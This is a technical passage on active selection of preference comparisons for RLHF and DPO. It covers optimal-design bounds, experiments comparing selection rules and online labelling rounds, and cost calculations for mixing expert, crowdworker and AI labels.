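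Their own method, Active Preference Optimization (APO), repeatedly fits the reward model, finds the prompt and pair with the most uncertain reward gap, and buys that label. They prove that the worst loss is at most of order $d\sqrt{\kappa/T}$, ignoring logarithms and the size of the coefficients. Here $d$ is the number of features, $T$ is the number of labels, and $\kappa$ is the largest value that $1/(p(1-p))$ could take for any candidate pair. $\kappa$ is 4 if all pairs are tied and 57 if gaps can reach 4 points. In the example above, $\kappa$ is about 10 billion, so with 1,000 labels the bound is in the thousands, far above the 11.5 points that random sampling loses. The bound is therefore too loose to show that APO beats random sampling in the case that motivates it, although the features make it clear that it does.

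### Choosing the whole batch in advance

APO uses each batch of labels to choose the next, but many teams send annotators all their comparisons at once. *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Scheid, Boursier and colleagues, 2024) shows how to choose the full set from the features alone. It leaves out the weight $p(1-p)$, which is unknown before labelling, and works with $V = \sum zz^\top$. A standard optimisation algorithm finds what share of the labels each pair should get, and annotators then label each pair in proportion to its share. Some pairs may need dozens of labels, which have to come from different people to count as independent.

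The proof that this works is short. On some prompt, let $z$ be the features of the truly best answer minus those of the answer that the learned coefficients $\hat w$ rank first. The model scores its own choice at least as high, so $\hat w^\top z \le 0$. The reward lost is therefore:

$$w^\top z \;\le\; (w-\hat w)^\top z \;\le\; \sqrt{(w-\hat w)^\top V (w-\hat w)}\;\sqrt{z^\top V^{-1} z}$$

Up to logarithmic factors, the first square root is of order $\sqrt d$. A G-optimal design controls the second. Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved that when every label has the same weight, the D- and G-optimal designs coincide, and that under this design $z^\top V^{-1}z$ is at most $d/T$ for every candidate pair. The second square root is therefore at most $\sqrt{d/T}$, and multiplying the two gives a worst loss of order $d/\sqrt T$.

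Scheid and colleagues also prove that no way of choosing $T$ pairs can improve on this rate in the worst case. Halving the worst-case loss therefore takes about four times as many labels.

The constants make the theorem useless for setting a budget. It requires at least $d^2$ labels, which for 4,096 features is 16.8 million labels, or $11.2 million at $0.67 each. It also assumes that rewards lie between -1 and 1, so no policy can lose more than 2 points, but the upper bound stays at or above 2 until there are about 70 billion labels. The upper and lower bounds have the same rate, but their constants differ by a factor of nearly 18,000. A team can still compute the design for a much smaller budget, but without the guarantee.

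They also show that no method can guarantee a small worst-case loss if prompts arrive one at a time and the team has to pick a pair from each before seeing the next. The last prompt may depend on a feature that none of the earlier pairs varied. It is therefore safer to collect all the prompts and answers before choosing which pairs to label.

### Choosing the annotator as well

*Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2024) studies how to choose annotators. It gives each annotator a consistency score $b$ for each subject, such as law or music. The chance of preferring the first answer becomes $\sigma(b\,w^\top z)$, so annotators with a higher $b$ pick the better answer more reliably. The information in a label becomes $b^2\,p(1-p)\,zz^\top$.

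| Reward gap | Weight of a label, $b=1$ | $b=2$ | $b=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 2.25 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 0.105 | 0.071 | 0.022 |

At a gap of 2, the least consistent annotator is the most informative. A very consistent annotator nearly always picks the better answer, so their labels show which answer is better but very little about the size of the gap. Mistakes become rarer as the gap grows, so how often an annotator makes them indicates its size.

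The algorithm starts with a small set of labels. It then picks the pair and annotator that together raise the determinant most, collects the label, refits the coefficients and repeats. With enough labels, this approaches the best D-optimal design over all combinations of pair and annotator. That design can't be worse than one that chooses only the pairs or only the annotators, because it is chosen from a larger set of designs.

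The same formula can account for prices if the team divides each label's contribution by its cost. For a near-tie, an annotator with $b=2$ is worth up to four times the price of one with $b=1$. At a gap of 2, the more consistent annotator is worth only two thirds of the other's price. This suggests sending hard comparisons to expensive experts and easy ones to crowdworkers.

Liu and colleagues take their result as a reason to have non-lawyers judge some legal answers. The mathematics doesn't fully support this, because it assumes that mistakes are random, and someone without legal training may consistently prefer a confident wrong answer. Biased AI judges break the same assumption. The theory also assumes that the consistency scores are known, but in practice a team has to estimate them from earlier labels.

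### Labelling until the order is clear

D- and G-optimal designs reduce uncertainty about reward gaps even when the winner is already obvious. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, aim instead to put the two answers in every pair in the right order, using as few labels as possible. They compare the estimated gap with its margin of error, as in these invented pairs:

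| Pair | Estimated gap | Margin of error | Plausible range | Margin minus gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 to 5.0 | -1.0 |
| B | 0.4 | 1.0 | -0.6 to 1.4 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.2 | -0.1 to 0.3 | 0.1 |

APO would label pair A, which has the widest range, although its winner is no longer in doubt. Uncertainty sampling, a common rule that picks the pair with the smallest estimated gap, would label pair C. Zhao and Jun's greedy rule would label pair B, where the margin minus the gap is largest.

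They also show how many labels a particular problem needs. The main quantity is:

$$\rho^* = \min_{\lambda}\,\max_{z}\,\frac{z^\top H(\lambda)^{-1} z}{(w^\top z)^2}, \qquad H(\lambda) = \sum_z \lambda_z\, p_z(1-p_z)\, zz^\top$$

Here $\lambda_z$ is the share of labels that goes to pair $z$. The numerator is the uncertainty about a pair's reward gap, and the denominator is the square of that gap. A larger gap allows more uncertainty, so pairs with large gaps need fewer labels.

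Suppose there are 100 features with one pair for each, and the reward gap is 1 for 99 of the pairs and 0.1 for the last. Then $\rho^*$ is about 905, while spreading the labels evenly gives about 40,100. These figures are relative, since the actual number of labels also depends on constants and logarithms. In general, for $d$ features and a smallest gap of $\varepsilon$, Zhao and Jun prove that APO's rule requires about $d/\varepsilon^2$ labels, while their greedy rule requires about $d + 1/\varepsilon^2$.

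Their lower bound shows that no method that always meets their accuracy target can do much better. Ignoring a logarithmic factor, the bound is at least $0.84\rho^*$ if no gap exceeds 2 points, and at least $0.14\rho^*$ if gaps can reach 4 points.

But the full algorithm behind the upper bound isn't practical. Its warm-up phase would take about 500 billion labels for 4,096 features and 10,000 pairs. At the end, it collects new labels for every pair it chose, because the proof holds only if the choice of pairs doesn't depend on the labels used in the final fit. Zhao and Jun test the greedy rule instead on real preference data.

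The goal of ranking all answers correctly is also debatable. Zhao and Jun reasonably argue that a reward model should do this, not just find the best answer. But in the example with 100 pairs, the ideal design uses 44% of its labels on the one close pair, where choosing the worse answer loses only 0.1 points. If that gap were 0.01, the share would be 99%. A team with a limited budget should probably stop labelling a pair once it knows the gap is too small to matter.

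### The best design depends on the answer

The weight $p(1-p)$ depends on the coefficients that the labels are used to estimate, so a team can't compute the best design before it has labels. *The Semi-Algebraic Geometry of Optimal Designs for the Bradley-Terry Model* (Kahle, Röttger and Schwabe, 2019) shows how much the best design can change with the coefficients. It studies comparisons among a few alternatives that each have their own score, with no shared features.

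If four bear stories are equally good, the D-optimal design spreads labels evenly over the six possible pairs. If their rewards are 0, 2, 4 and 6, it compares only neighbours in the ranking, which are first with second, second with third, and third with fourth. Comparing the best story with the worst would add little information, because the best would almost certainly win. When rewards are evenly spaced, the design compares only neighbours once the gap between them reaches about 1.1.

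A wrong guess about the rewards means collecting more labels in either case. If the rewards are 0, 2, 4 and 6, spreading labels over all six pairs takes about 63% more labels than comparing only neighbours to reach the same determinant. If the stories are equally good, comparing only neighbours takes about 26% more than using all six pairs.

The simplest response is to treat every pair as a tie, which makes all the weights equal. As *Optimal $2^K$ Paired Comparison Designs for Third-Order Interactions* (2019) explains, the Bradley-Terry information matrix then matches that of an ordinary linear model. Scheid and colleagues in effect do this. The error is modest if most gaps are below 2, since the weights of those pairs differ by a factor of at most 2.4, but a pair with a gap of 4 has a weight 14 times smaller than a tie.

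Alternatively, a team can estimate the weights from labels it already has, as Liu and colleagues do after every purchase. *Eliciting Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (2026) calls such plug-in estimates the typical solution. For example, a team could buy a tenth of its labels at random, fit a rough reward model, and use its predicted gaps to choose the rest. The early estimates will be poor when there are fewer labels than features, because $M$ then has no inverse. The usual fix is to add a small constant to the diagonal of $M$.

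### When features don't capture quality

Under the linear model, the team learns from every label about answers that nobody has compared. Aouad and colleagues assume the opposite, which is largely why their gains grow only with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of labels, while the linear model's errors shrink like $1/\sqrt T$. Real reward models fall between the two, and the design theory applies more when the features are better.

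If the features miss something that matters, no design based on them can target it. Suppose two medical answers have almost the same features but one gives a dangerous dose. Then $z$ is close to zero, and every rule above ranks the pair near the bottom, although it may be the most important in the pool. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that inadequate features can bias the reward model and lead to a worse policy. More labels won't remove that bias. A team should therefore reserve part of its budget for pairs chosen at random or by subject experts.

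Features also change during training because developers usually train the whole reward model, not just its final layer. Pairs that looked informative at the start may therefore be redundant by the end. Zhao and Jun avoid this by freezing the language model and training only a final layer, which keeps their experiments close to the theory but makes them less like ordinary practice.

### From an accurate reward model to a good policy

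A team that wants a good policy needs accurate coefficients only where they affect what the policy writes. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, choose pairs for DPO on this basis. They judge each design by how far the final policy falls short of the best possible one on the KL-penalized objective. Their upper and lower bounds on this shortfall match, and both involve the trace of a matrix.

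A rough calculation shows where the trace comes from. Under the KL-penalised objective, the shortfall of any policy equals $\beta$ times its KL divergence from the best policy. If the coefficients are off by a small amount $e$, this is approximately $e^\top C e/(2\beta)$. Here $C$ measures how much the features vary among the best policy's answers to the same prompt. Averaging over the errors, whose covariance is $M^{-1}$, gives:

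$$\text{expected shortfall} \approx \frac{1}{2\beta}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(C M^{-1}\big)$$

This is A-optimality with extra weight on the features that the policy varies. In the earlier example with two features and 100 labels at a tie, if the variance in $C$ is 1 for the first feature and 0.04 for the second, the D-, A- and G-optimal designs all split the labels evenly. The best design for the policy puts 83 labels on the first feature and 17 on the second, which reduces the expected shortfall by about 31% compared with the even split.

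In the formula, the same errors in the coefficients also cause a larger shortfall when $\beta$ is small, because a weaker penalty lets the policy act on them more strongly. The shortfall is inversely proportional to the number of labels, so doubling the labels halves it. This is faster than the $1/\sqrt T$ rate above, partly because the shortfall here is an average over prompts rather than the value for the worst one.

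Before any labelling, a team doesn't know the best policy, so it can't calculate $C$ exactly. It could substitute answers from the reference policy, which should work reasonably well if the KL penalty keeps the two policies close. Han and colleagues also assume that the model being trained can represent the best policy.

Accurate coefficients on the labelled pairs may not be enough if the policy can choose very different answers. In a simulation by Liu and colleagues, the error in the coefficients kept falling as labels were added, but the policy that picked the highest-scoring answer didn't improve. They attribute this kind of failure to poor coverage, meaning that the comparisons contained too little information about some answers the policy could choose. Their remedy is a pessimistic policy, which uses the lowest reward consistent with the labels instead of the best estimate. A team can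 also improve coverage by adding answers from newer versions of the policy to the pool, because only pairs from the pool can be selected for labelling.

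## Choosing comparisons and collecting them in rounds: what experiments show

To add answers from newer versions of the policy, a team has to label in rounds, with some training in between. The new answers are on-policy data, sampled from the current version of the model, so annotators judge the mistakes it makes now. The team has to decide how large each round should be and which pairs to label. The results of two experiments from 2026 seem to conflict on whether the choice of pairs matters. One matched the result of 200,000 labels with fewer than 20,000, while in the other, random pairs did about as well as selected ones.

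### Four ways to collect labels

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026), Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared four procedures. All four started from the same 9-billion-parameter Gemma model after SFT and used the same 200,000 prompts, with one comparison per prompt. To simulate the labels, a much larger reward model, built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback, scored both answers, and the simulator drew a winner at random using the Bradley-Terry probability.

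In offline training, the standard pipeline, the starting model writes all the answers, the reward model trains once on all the labels, and the policy then trains against that reward model. The team keeps the saved version of the policy that does best on a set of test prompts.

Periodic training repeats this in rounds of 25,600 labels. After each round, the team retrains the reward model and the policy from their starting weights, using all the labels so far. The new policy then generates the answers for the next round. Collecting 200,000 labels takes about eight rounds.

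In online training, each round collects only 64 labels. The current policy generates 16 answers to each of 64 prompts, and the simulator compares two randomly chosen answers per prompt. The reward model and the policy each get a small update, and the process repeats with new prompts. The policy also trains on the answers that the reward model scores highest and lowest, including answers to 64 additional unlabeled prompts.

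Earlier online methods often improved for a while and then collapsed. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive number, which they call an affirmative nudge, to the training signal for each answer. For example, if the reward model gives one answer a 70% chance of beating another, the usual signal is +0.2 for the likely winner and -0.2 for the likely loser. A nudge of 0.05 (a value made up for this example) changes these to +0.25 and -0.15, so training raises the likely winner's probability more strongly than it lowers the loser's.

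Information-directed exploration is online training with a different way of choosing the pair to label. The team attaches 100 small networks to the reward model, which adds less than 5% to its size. Each network separately estimates the chance that one answer beats the other, and the simulator labels the pair for which these estimates vary most. If all 100 estimates are 50%, the networks all predict a tie and the variance is zero. If half are 20% and half are 80%, the average is still 50%, but the variance is 0.09 and a label would help show which estimates are closer to correct.

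In one example, the prompt asked whether a comment about water-rich foods was positive or negative. The pair with the least variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing, while the pair with the most was "positive" and "Neutral." This rule is approximately D-optimal selection with a stronger preference for close calls, since it multiplies the uncertainty about the reward gap by $p^2(1-p)^2$ instead of $p(1-p)$.

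### What the tenfold saving includes

The test measured how strongly the simulator preferred each trained model's answers to the starting model's on 1,000 new prompts. All three alternatives did much better than offline training. With 20,000 labels, information-directed exploration reached a win rate that offline training needed more than 200,000 labels to match. At $0.67 per label, the labels would cost $13,400 instead of more than $134,000.

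This saving is for the whole package. Asghari and colleagues conclude that online learning and exploration each bring large gains, but they don't give a separate multiple for each. Their four procedures differ in these ways:

| Comparison | What changes |
|---|---|
| Periodic against offline | Fresh answers every 25,600 labels |
| Online against periodic | Fresh answers every 64 labels, incremental training, the nudge, and extra training on high- and low-scoring answers |
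| Information-directed against online | The choice of pair, and a slightly larger reward model |

Only the last comparison comes close to isolating exploration. The larger reward model is probably not important, because enlarging the reward model in the same way didn't help the other procedures. A team that adopts only the selection rule should therefore not expect a tenfold saving. According to the paper, earlier work on active exploration reported two- to fivefold savings.

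The paper also projects a 1,000-fold saving, with one million labels matching a billion collected offline. This is an extrapolation. Asghari and colleagues fitted each procedure's win rate $w$ after $n$ labels with:

$$w(n) = 1 - \tfrac12\Big(\frac{n}{a}\Big)^{-b}$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between procedures. If exploration has exponent $b_1$ and offline training $b_2$, the saving grows in proportion to $n^{\,b_1/b_2-1}$. A saving of 10 times at 20,000 labels and 1,000 times at a million implies that $b_1$ is about 2.2 times $b_2$. If $b_1$ were only 1.8 times $b_2$, the saving at a million labels would be about 230 times. The projection also extends the offline curve to 5,000 times as many labels as the largest run used, and assumes that both procedures eventually win every comparison.

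Another difficulty is that the simulator both supplied the labels and judged the results. Its choices were noisy, but they came from a single set of preferences, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method handles annotators with different preferences.

### Random pairs in online DPO

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested active selection in online DPO, in which the current policy writes new answers throughout training and a judge labels pairs of them. The researchers trained four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters on prompts about helpfulness, harmlessness and general instructions, with 10,000 examples for each. Reward models and versions of GPT-5 supplied all the labels. In each run, the same judge labelled the training pairs and compared the final model with the SFT model.

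The active method first selects the prompts on which the policy's answers have the highest entropy, then picks the pairs of answers to those prompts with the largest gap in implicit reward, which is $\beta$ times the $h_\theta$ in the DPO loss. The baseline picks pairs at random, with the same number of labels. The table shows the number of combinations of model, dataset and judge in which each method had the higher average win rate over three runs.

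| Judge | Active selection higher | Random higher |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, a weak reward model | 2 | 7 |
| Skywork, a strong reward model | 5 | 4 |
| Beaver, a reward model for safety | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-5 family | 0 | 6 |
| Total | 10 | 17 |

Many of these differences are smaller than the variation between runs. The GPT-5 results are clearer because random selection did better in all six comparisons, by 3 to 19 percentage points. With GPT-5 as the judge, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model won 54.7% of comparisons after training on random pairs and 49.0% after training on selected ones, which is no better than before training. This selection rule seems to have done some harm when the labels were good.

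The rule appeared to help only in runs that were prone to collapse. When Gemma-2B was trained for harmlessness on random pairs, its average accuracy on general tests fell by 9.6 points with the Beaver judge and 12.4 with DeBERTa. With active selection, accuracy hardly changed. Results varied greatly across the random runs, and the Beaver figures are about what one collapse in three runs would produce. In one such collapse, Gemma-2B's answers shrank from 206 characters to zero while its win rate with the Beaver judge rose above 70%.

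But active selection didn't protect every model. On general instructions with the DeBERTa judge, the Llama model lost 9.4 points of accuracy with active selection and gained 1.1 with random pairs. A team worried about collapse should check answer lengths and general test scores during training, however it chooses pairs.

Oh and colleagues also object to the computing time that active selection takes. One cycle of selecting, labelling and training took 181 seconds with it and 9 seconds without. The difference matters when labels are nearly free. But if a cycle labels 64 pairs, the batch size in these runs, human labels at $0.67 each would cost about $43, while the extra 172 seconds of computing would cost less than 50 cents even at $10 an hour. For a team with paid annotators, the extra time matters mainly if the annotators have to wait.

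### Why the results differ

The two teams used different baselines. DeepMind's tenfold saving is relative to offline training, whereas Oh and colleagues' baseline used random pairs that already came from the current policy. Fresh answers therefore account for some unknown part of DeepMind's saving. If they account for most of it, most of the apparent conflict could disappear.

The selection rules also differ. Oh and colleagues select pairs with large predicted gaps, where the policy already strongly prefers one response, whereas design theory, including the work of Zhao and Jun, favours pairs whose winner is still uncertain. DPO also makes only a small update when a confident prediction is correct. If the implicit rewards of the two responses differ by 3, the pair gets about 5% of the maximum weight in the update when the judge agrees with the policy, and 95% when the judge disagrees.

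At the start of training, every implicit reward is zero, so the rule can't rank anything. Later, the gaps between rewards show how far training has moved the policy, which may have little to do with how uncertain anyone is about the better answer. The experiment is good evidence against this heuristic, but it doesn't test optimal design. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that they tried only one active method.

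The two teams also used the labels to train different things. At DeepMind, the labels trained a reward model, which then scored many new answers, so one informative label could influence training on many other answers. Asghari and colleagues also tried online methods without a reward model. These improved somewhat on offline training but were not competitive with their main online method. In online DPO, each label trains the policy directly, and there is no separate measure of the policy's uncertainty.

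### Reward models and DPO need different pairs

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) helps to separate these explanations because the team used the same selected pairs to train a reward model and, separately, to train an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO. Thirty open models answered each of about 60,000 prompts, and each rule picked one pair of answers per prompt. A language model scored the answers to decide the winner. The table gives the improvement over the starting model, on a scale from 0 to 1.

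| Rule | Which pairs it picks | After DPO, average of four tests | Reward model, RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any two answers | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| InfoMax | Most uncertain winner | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | Two answers that may both be the best | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| DRTS | One probably good, one probably bad | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | Largest plausible gap in quality | +0.120 | +0.339 |
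| DeltaQwen | Qwen3 32B against Qwen3 0.6B | +0.137 | +0.100 |

InfoMax is the closest of these to information-directed exploration. It did worse than random selection for DPO and slightly better for the reward model, though the second difference is within the noise. This fits the idea that uncertain pairs are more useful to a reward model than to DPO. Large gaps alone can't explain why Oh and colleagues' rule failed, since DRTS and DeltaUCB select for large gaps and did very well.

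The difference may come from what the gaps measure. DRTS and DeltaUCB use a separate reward model that estimates its own uncertainty. DeltaUCB compares the highest plausible reward of one answer with the lowest plausible reward of the other. The candidate answers for both methods came from 30 models of very different ability, so a large gap usually separated a good answer from a poor one. Oh and colleagues took all their candidates from one policy and used the same policy to estimate the gap.

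Training DPO on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by DRTS or DeltaUCB produced a better model than training it on 60,000 random pairs. But much of the advantage came from AlpacaEval 2, where another language model judges the answers. DRTS gained 0.259 on that benchmark and random selection gained 0.077, while in school mathematics the gains were 0.055 and 0.024. Random selection did much better with two alternatives to DPO, although it needed large datasets.

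DeltaQwen's pairs, like those used to train Olmo 3, need no label. DeltaQwen had the best DPO average of all, but its advantage disappeared with the two alternatives to DPO, and the reward model trained on its pairs was poor. If a team can get clearly better and clearly worse answers from existing models, it probably shouldn't pay people to confirm which is which. Human labels are worth more for training a reward model, or on subjects where no existing model is reliably better.

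### Sending only the uncertain prompts to annotators

Singhal, Huang and Fayek (2026), in *AERO*, build this division of labour into online training. In each round, AERO works as follows:

1. The policy writes 20 answers to each of 128 prompts.
2. Twenty small reward models vote for the best answer to each prompt.
3. A statistical rule splits the prompts into those with high disagreement and those with low disagreement.
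4. For a prompt with high disagreement, one reward model chosen at random picks its favourite answer. The opponent is the answer whose reward gap with that favourite is most uncertain, and a judge labels the pair.
5. For a prompt with low disagreement, the reward models choose the pair they are most confident about and label it themselves.
6. The policy trains on both kinds of pair with DPO. The reward models train only on the judge's labels, so they don't learn from their own mistakes.

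The measure of disagreement is the vote entropy, $-\sum_j \hat p_j \log \hat p_j$, where $\hat p_j$ is the share of votes for answer $j$. It is zero when all 20 models agree and 0.69 when they split evenly between two answers. In one check, the typical prompt scored 0.41, which is close to a 17-3 split. AERO sends every prompt to the judge for its first eight rounds, using 1,024 labels, because the reward models are not yet accurate enough for their votes to be useful.

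The judge was another reward model, without random noise. In the main experiment, with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, AERO used 27,300 of its labels per run and ordinary online DPO used 64,000. The results on AlpacaEval 2, corrected for the length of the answers, were:

| Model | Online DPO | Labels | AERO | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 12.9 | 64,000 | 15.3 | 31,500 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8.8 | 64,000 | 11.7 | 27,300 |
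| Llama-3-8B | 40.5 | 38,400 | 44.4 | 18,300 |

AERO therefore did better with about half the labels or fewer. However, the online DPO and 8B scores come from single runs, and the 8B models' scores on a harder test, Arena-Hard, weren't clearly different after controlling for style. SEA, an earlier active method, came close to AERO's final scores with about 45 to 65% more labels.

In another experiment, the same share of prompts went to the judge, but they were chosen at random. The average win rate was lower at every label budget, so AERO's advantage comes partly from choosing the right prompts, not just from using fewer labels.

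The main experiment used 36,700 fewer labels per run than online DPO, which would save about $24,600 if people supplied the labels at $0.67 each. It also used about 31 more GPU-hours, which would cost $54 at $1.75 an hour. But the reward models agreed with the judge on only 76.4% of the pairs they labelled themselves. If the reward models share a bias, the policy will learn it from these labels, and agreement among the models will hide it. A team should check for this by sending a random sample of the low-disagreement prompts to people.

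AERO also discards near-ties, which are pairs where the typical reward model gives each answer a 29% to 71% chance of winning. Singhal and colleagues found that removing this filter made only a small difference, so its use seems to be only weak evidence against labelling near-ties.

### Exploring with the policy itself

Choosing among a policy's answers helps only if some of them are worth comparing. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) instead change what the policy writes. Their method, DEPO, described in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, adds a bonus to the DPO objective for types of answers that past comparisons have covered poorly. The bonus is proportional to $\sqrt{z^\top V^{-1}z}$, the same uncertainty measure used in G-optimal design, computed from features in the language model's internal representation of each answer.

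Researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model for three rounds, using labels from a reward model. The same reward model then measured how often the trained model beat the starting model.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts like those in training, DPO | 62.4% | 66.6% | 72.5% |
| Prompts like those in training, DEPO | 62.6% | 68.9% | 74.1% |
| General prompts, DPO | 78.1% | 87.1% | 91.2% |
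| General prompts, DEPO | 80.2% | 89.5% | 92.8% |

On prompts like those in training, two more rounds raised ordinary DPO's win rate by about 10 points, while the bonus added only 1.6 points by the end. Each round also brought new labels, so the 10-point gain can't be credited to fresh answers alone. The bonus looked better on AlpacaEval 2, where the final score was 41.6 with DEPO and 36.1 with DPO. It also helped on programming problems, where the program that passed more tests was labeled as the better one. The final model solved 18.8% of the medium problems with DEPO and 14.5% with DPO.

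A separate test of DEPO shows the benefit of fresh answers more directly. After three rounds, the average reward was 0.21 when both answers in each pair came from the current policy, and -2.63 when one came from the previous round's policy and the other from the original model. This was probably because the original model's answers had become too easy to beat. The win rates were much closer, at 92.5% and 91.7%, because both trained models already beat the starting model nearly every time.

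### Choosing pairs when there is only one round

Some teams can't train between rounds because they have hired annotators for a single week or can reach a group of experts only once. An older method, AEPO, suits them because it needs no reward model. In *Annotation-Efficient Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, Jinnai and Honda (2024) generated up to 128 answers per prompt and chose two to label. They favored answers that resembled many of the others, which they treated as a sign of quality, but that differed from each other.

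They compared AEPO with labelling two random answers per prompt, and with labelling more answers to fewer prompts for the same total number of annotations. A reward model supplied the labels, and a different one estimated how often the trained model beat the SFT model:

| Method | General instructions | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two random answers per prompt | 57.1% | 61.5% | 68.3% |
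| AEPO's two answers per prompt | 60.3% | 62.1% | 71.6% |
| Four answers, half the prompts | 58.2% | 62.1% | 69.4% |
| Eight answers, a quarter of the prompts | 58.0% | 63.0% | 64.2% |

AEPO gained about three points on general instructions and harmlessness but had no clear advantage on helpfulness. With a second judge model, the gains were about 1.4 and 1.3 points, and random pairs did better on helpfulness. Choosing the most typical answers without requiring variety did worse than random selection on general instructions. Variety therefore seems to be the important part of the rule, and a team can get it by measuring how similar the answers are.

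### How many rounds to plan

Shorter rounds keep the labels closer to what the policy now writes. Asghari and colleagues note that the benefit of periodic training grows as the rounds shrink, but so does the number of times the team has to train new models. With human annotators, each break also has a labour cost. If $A$ annotators earn $w$ dollars an hour and wait for $h$ paid hours, and computing and staff time cost $C$, a break between rounds costs:

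$$W = A\,w\,h + C$$

Suppose an extra round produces the same improvement as buying a fraction $g$ more labels. With $n$ labels at a price of $c_P$, the extra round is worth its cost if:

$$g\,c_P\,n > W$$

Suppose a team has 40 annotators who earn $20 an hour. Each label takes about two minutes and costs $0.67, so the 50,000 labels the team plans to buy will cost $33,500. Computing and staff time cost $300 for each break between rounds.

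| What annotators do during a break | Cost of the break | Extra labels the round must be worth |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for 8 hours | $6,700 | 20% |
| Wait for 1 hour | $1,100 | 3% |
| Do other useful work | $300 | 1% |

If everyone has to wait a day between rounds, the team should probably plan two or three rounds. If the annotators have other work, it can run many more, and six to ten would be reasonable for 50,000 labels. These numbers are judgements, because none of these experiments varied the number of rounds with real annotators and a fixed number of labels. During a break, annotators can write demonstrations, give second opinions on earlier pairs, or keep labelling answers from the old policy. The last option is the easiest to organise, but those labels will be slightly out of date.

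Time is also a limit. Forty people working eight hours each produce about 9,600 labels a day, so 50,000 labels take a little over five days. Two one-day breaks extend the project to just over a week, and nine would nearly triple its original length.

A team can decide when another round is due by reusing the $134 test that checks a reward model on new prompts, this time with fresh answers from the current policy. If the reward model agrees with people much less often than it does on held-out pairs from the last round, its labels are out of date. A drop of less than about six points could easily be chance. If there is no clear drop, more optimisation is a better next step than another round.

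The rounds probably shouldn't all be the same size. In *Spend Wisely*, Yang, Feng and colleagues (2025) studied a related process in which a model writes its own solutions, a program keeps the correct ones, and the model trains on them. For a simple version of the problem, they prove that the best round size grows exponentially from one round to the next. Each round shrinks the errors left over from earlier ones, so precision matters most near the end. If each round halves those errors, the best plan doubles the number of examples each time.

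They then tested this with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on three sets of mathematics problems. At the middle level of difficulty, accuracy rose from 35.0% to 47.3% with rounds that doubled in size, compared with 41.7% for the best plan with rounds of equal size. The plans didn't all use the same amount of computing, so the difference in scores may not be due to the schedule alone.

The argument is weaker for preference labels because a team can reuse labels from earlier rounds, while the theory assumes each round's data is used only once. Early labels still become less useful as the policy changes, so moderate growth in round size makes sense. For 50,000 labels in three rounds, doubling gives about 7,000, 14,000 and 29,000. The first round shouldn't be much smaller than a few thousand labels, because Gao and colleagues' reward models learned little from fewer than about 2,000.

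Updating after every 64 labels, as at DeepMind, is harder with human annotators. Forty of them would finish a batch in just over three minutes. If they waited the extra 172 seconds that Oh and colleagues' selection rule takes, the waiting would cost about $38 per batch, nearly as much as the labels. A queue avoids this wait by letting the system select and prepare the next batch while people label the current one. The answers they label are then one update old, but much more recent than those in a round of 25,600.

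## Mixing expert labels, comparisons and AI judges

The plans so far use one kind of label at one price. A team can often choose between an expert at $90 an hour, a crowdworker at $0.67 per comparison and a language model at about a tenth of a cent. The team can also ask for an exact answer, a rating or a choice between two options. The best mixture depends on how much information each label provides for its price.

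### Exact labels and comparisons

In *Labels or Preferences?*, Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026) consider a team with a large pool of items to score, such as online messages rated for politeness. Two AI models have already guessed every score for free. The team can pay an annotator a price of 1 to judge which guess is closer to the truth, or a price of $\rho$ to give the exact score, which also reveals which guess was closer.

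Suppose the team wants to estimate the average score. Three quantities determine what it should buy:

- $e_1$ is the variance explained with the exact label, which is all the variance in the scores.
- $e_2$ is the variance explained with the comparison and the AI guesses.
- $e_3$ is the variance explained with neither kind of label, using only the AI guesses and other known features of the item.

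Dong and colleagues prove that comparisons are worth buying when:

$$\rho > \frac{e_1-e_3}{e_2-e_3}$$

The numerator is what an exact label adds to the free information, and the denominator is what a comparison adds. If an exact label adds twice as much as a comparison, the team should buy some comparisons once it costs more than twice as much.

The best proportions follow from the paper's formula for the variance of the estimate. Let $q$ be the share of annotated items that get the exact label. Every annotated item costs at least 1, and a share $q$ of them cost $\rho-1$ more. With a fixed budget and a pool too large to annotate in full, the variance that labels can reduce is proportional to:

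$$\big[1+(\rho-1)q\big]\Big[\frac{e_1-e_2}{q}+(e_2-e_3)\Big]$$

The left-hand bracket is the average price of an annotated item, and a higher price means fewer items. The right-hand bracket grows as $q$ shrinks, because only exact labels can reveal $e_1-e_2$. Multiplying out leaves two terms that depend on $q$, namely $(e_1-e_2)/q$ and $(\rho-1)(e_2-e_3)q$. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives:

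$$q^* = \sqrt{\frac{e_1-e_2}{(\rho-1)(e_2-e_3)}}$$

Suppose $e_1$, $e_2$ and $e_3$ are 1, 0.6 and 0.2, and an exact label costs 5. The threshold is $0.8/0.4 = 2$, so comparisons are worth buying, and $q^*$ is one half. With 3,000 to spend, the team should buy 500 exact labels and 500 comparisons instead of 600 exact labels, which still puts 83% of the money into exact labels. The table shows how the answer changes with the price.

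| Price of an exact label | Share of annotated items that get one | Share of the money | Reduction in variance compared with exact labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 100% | None |
| 5 | 50% | 83% | 10% |
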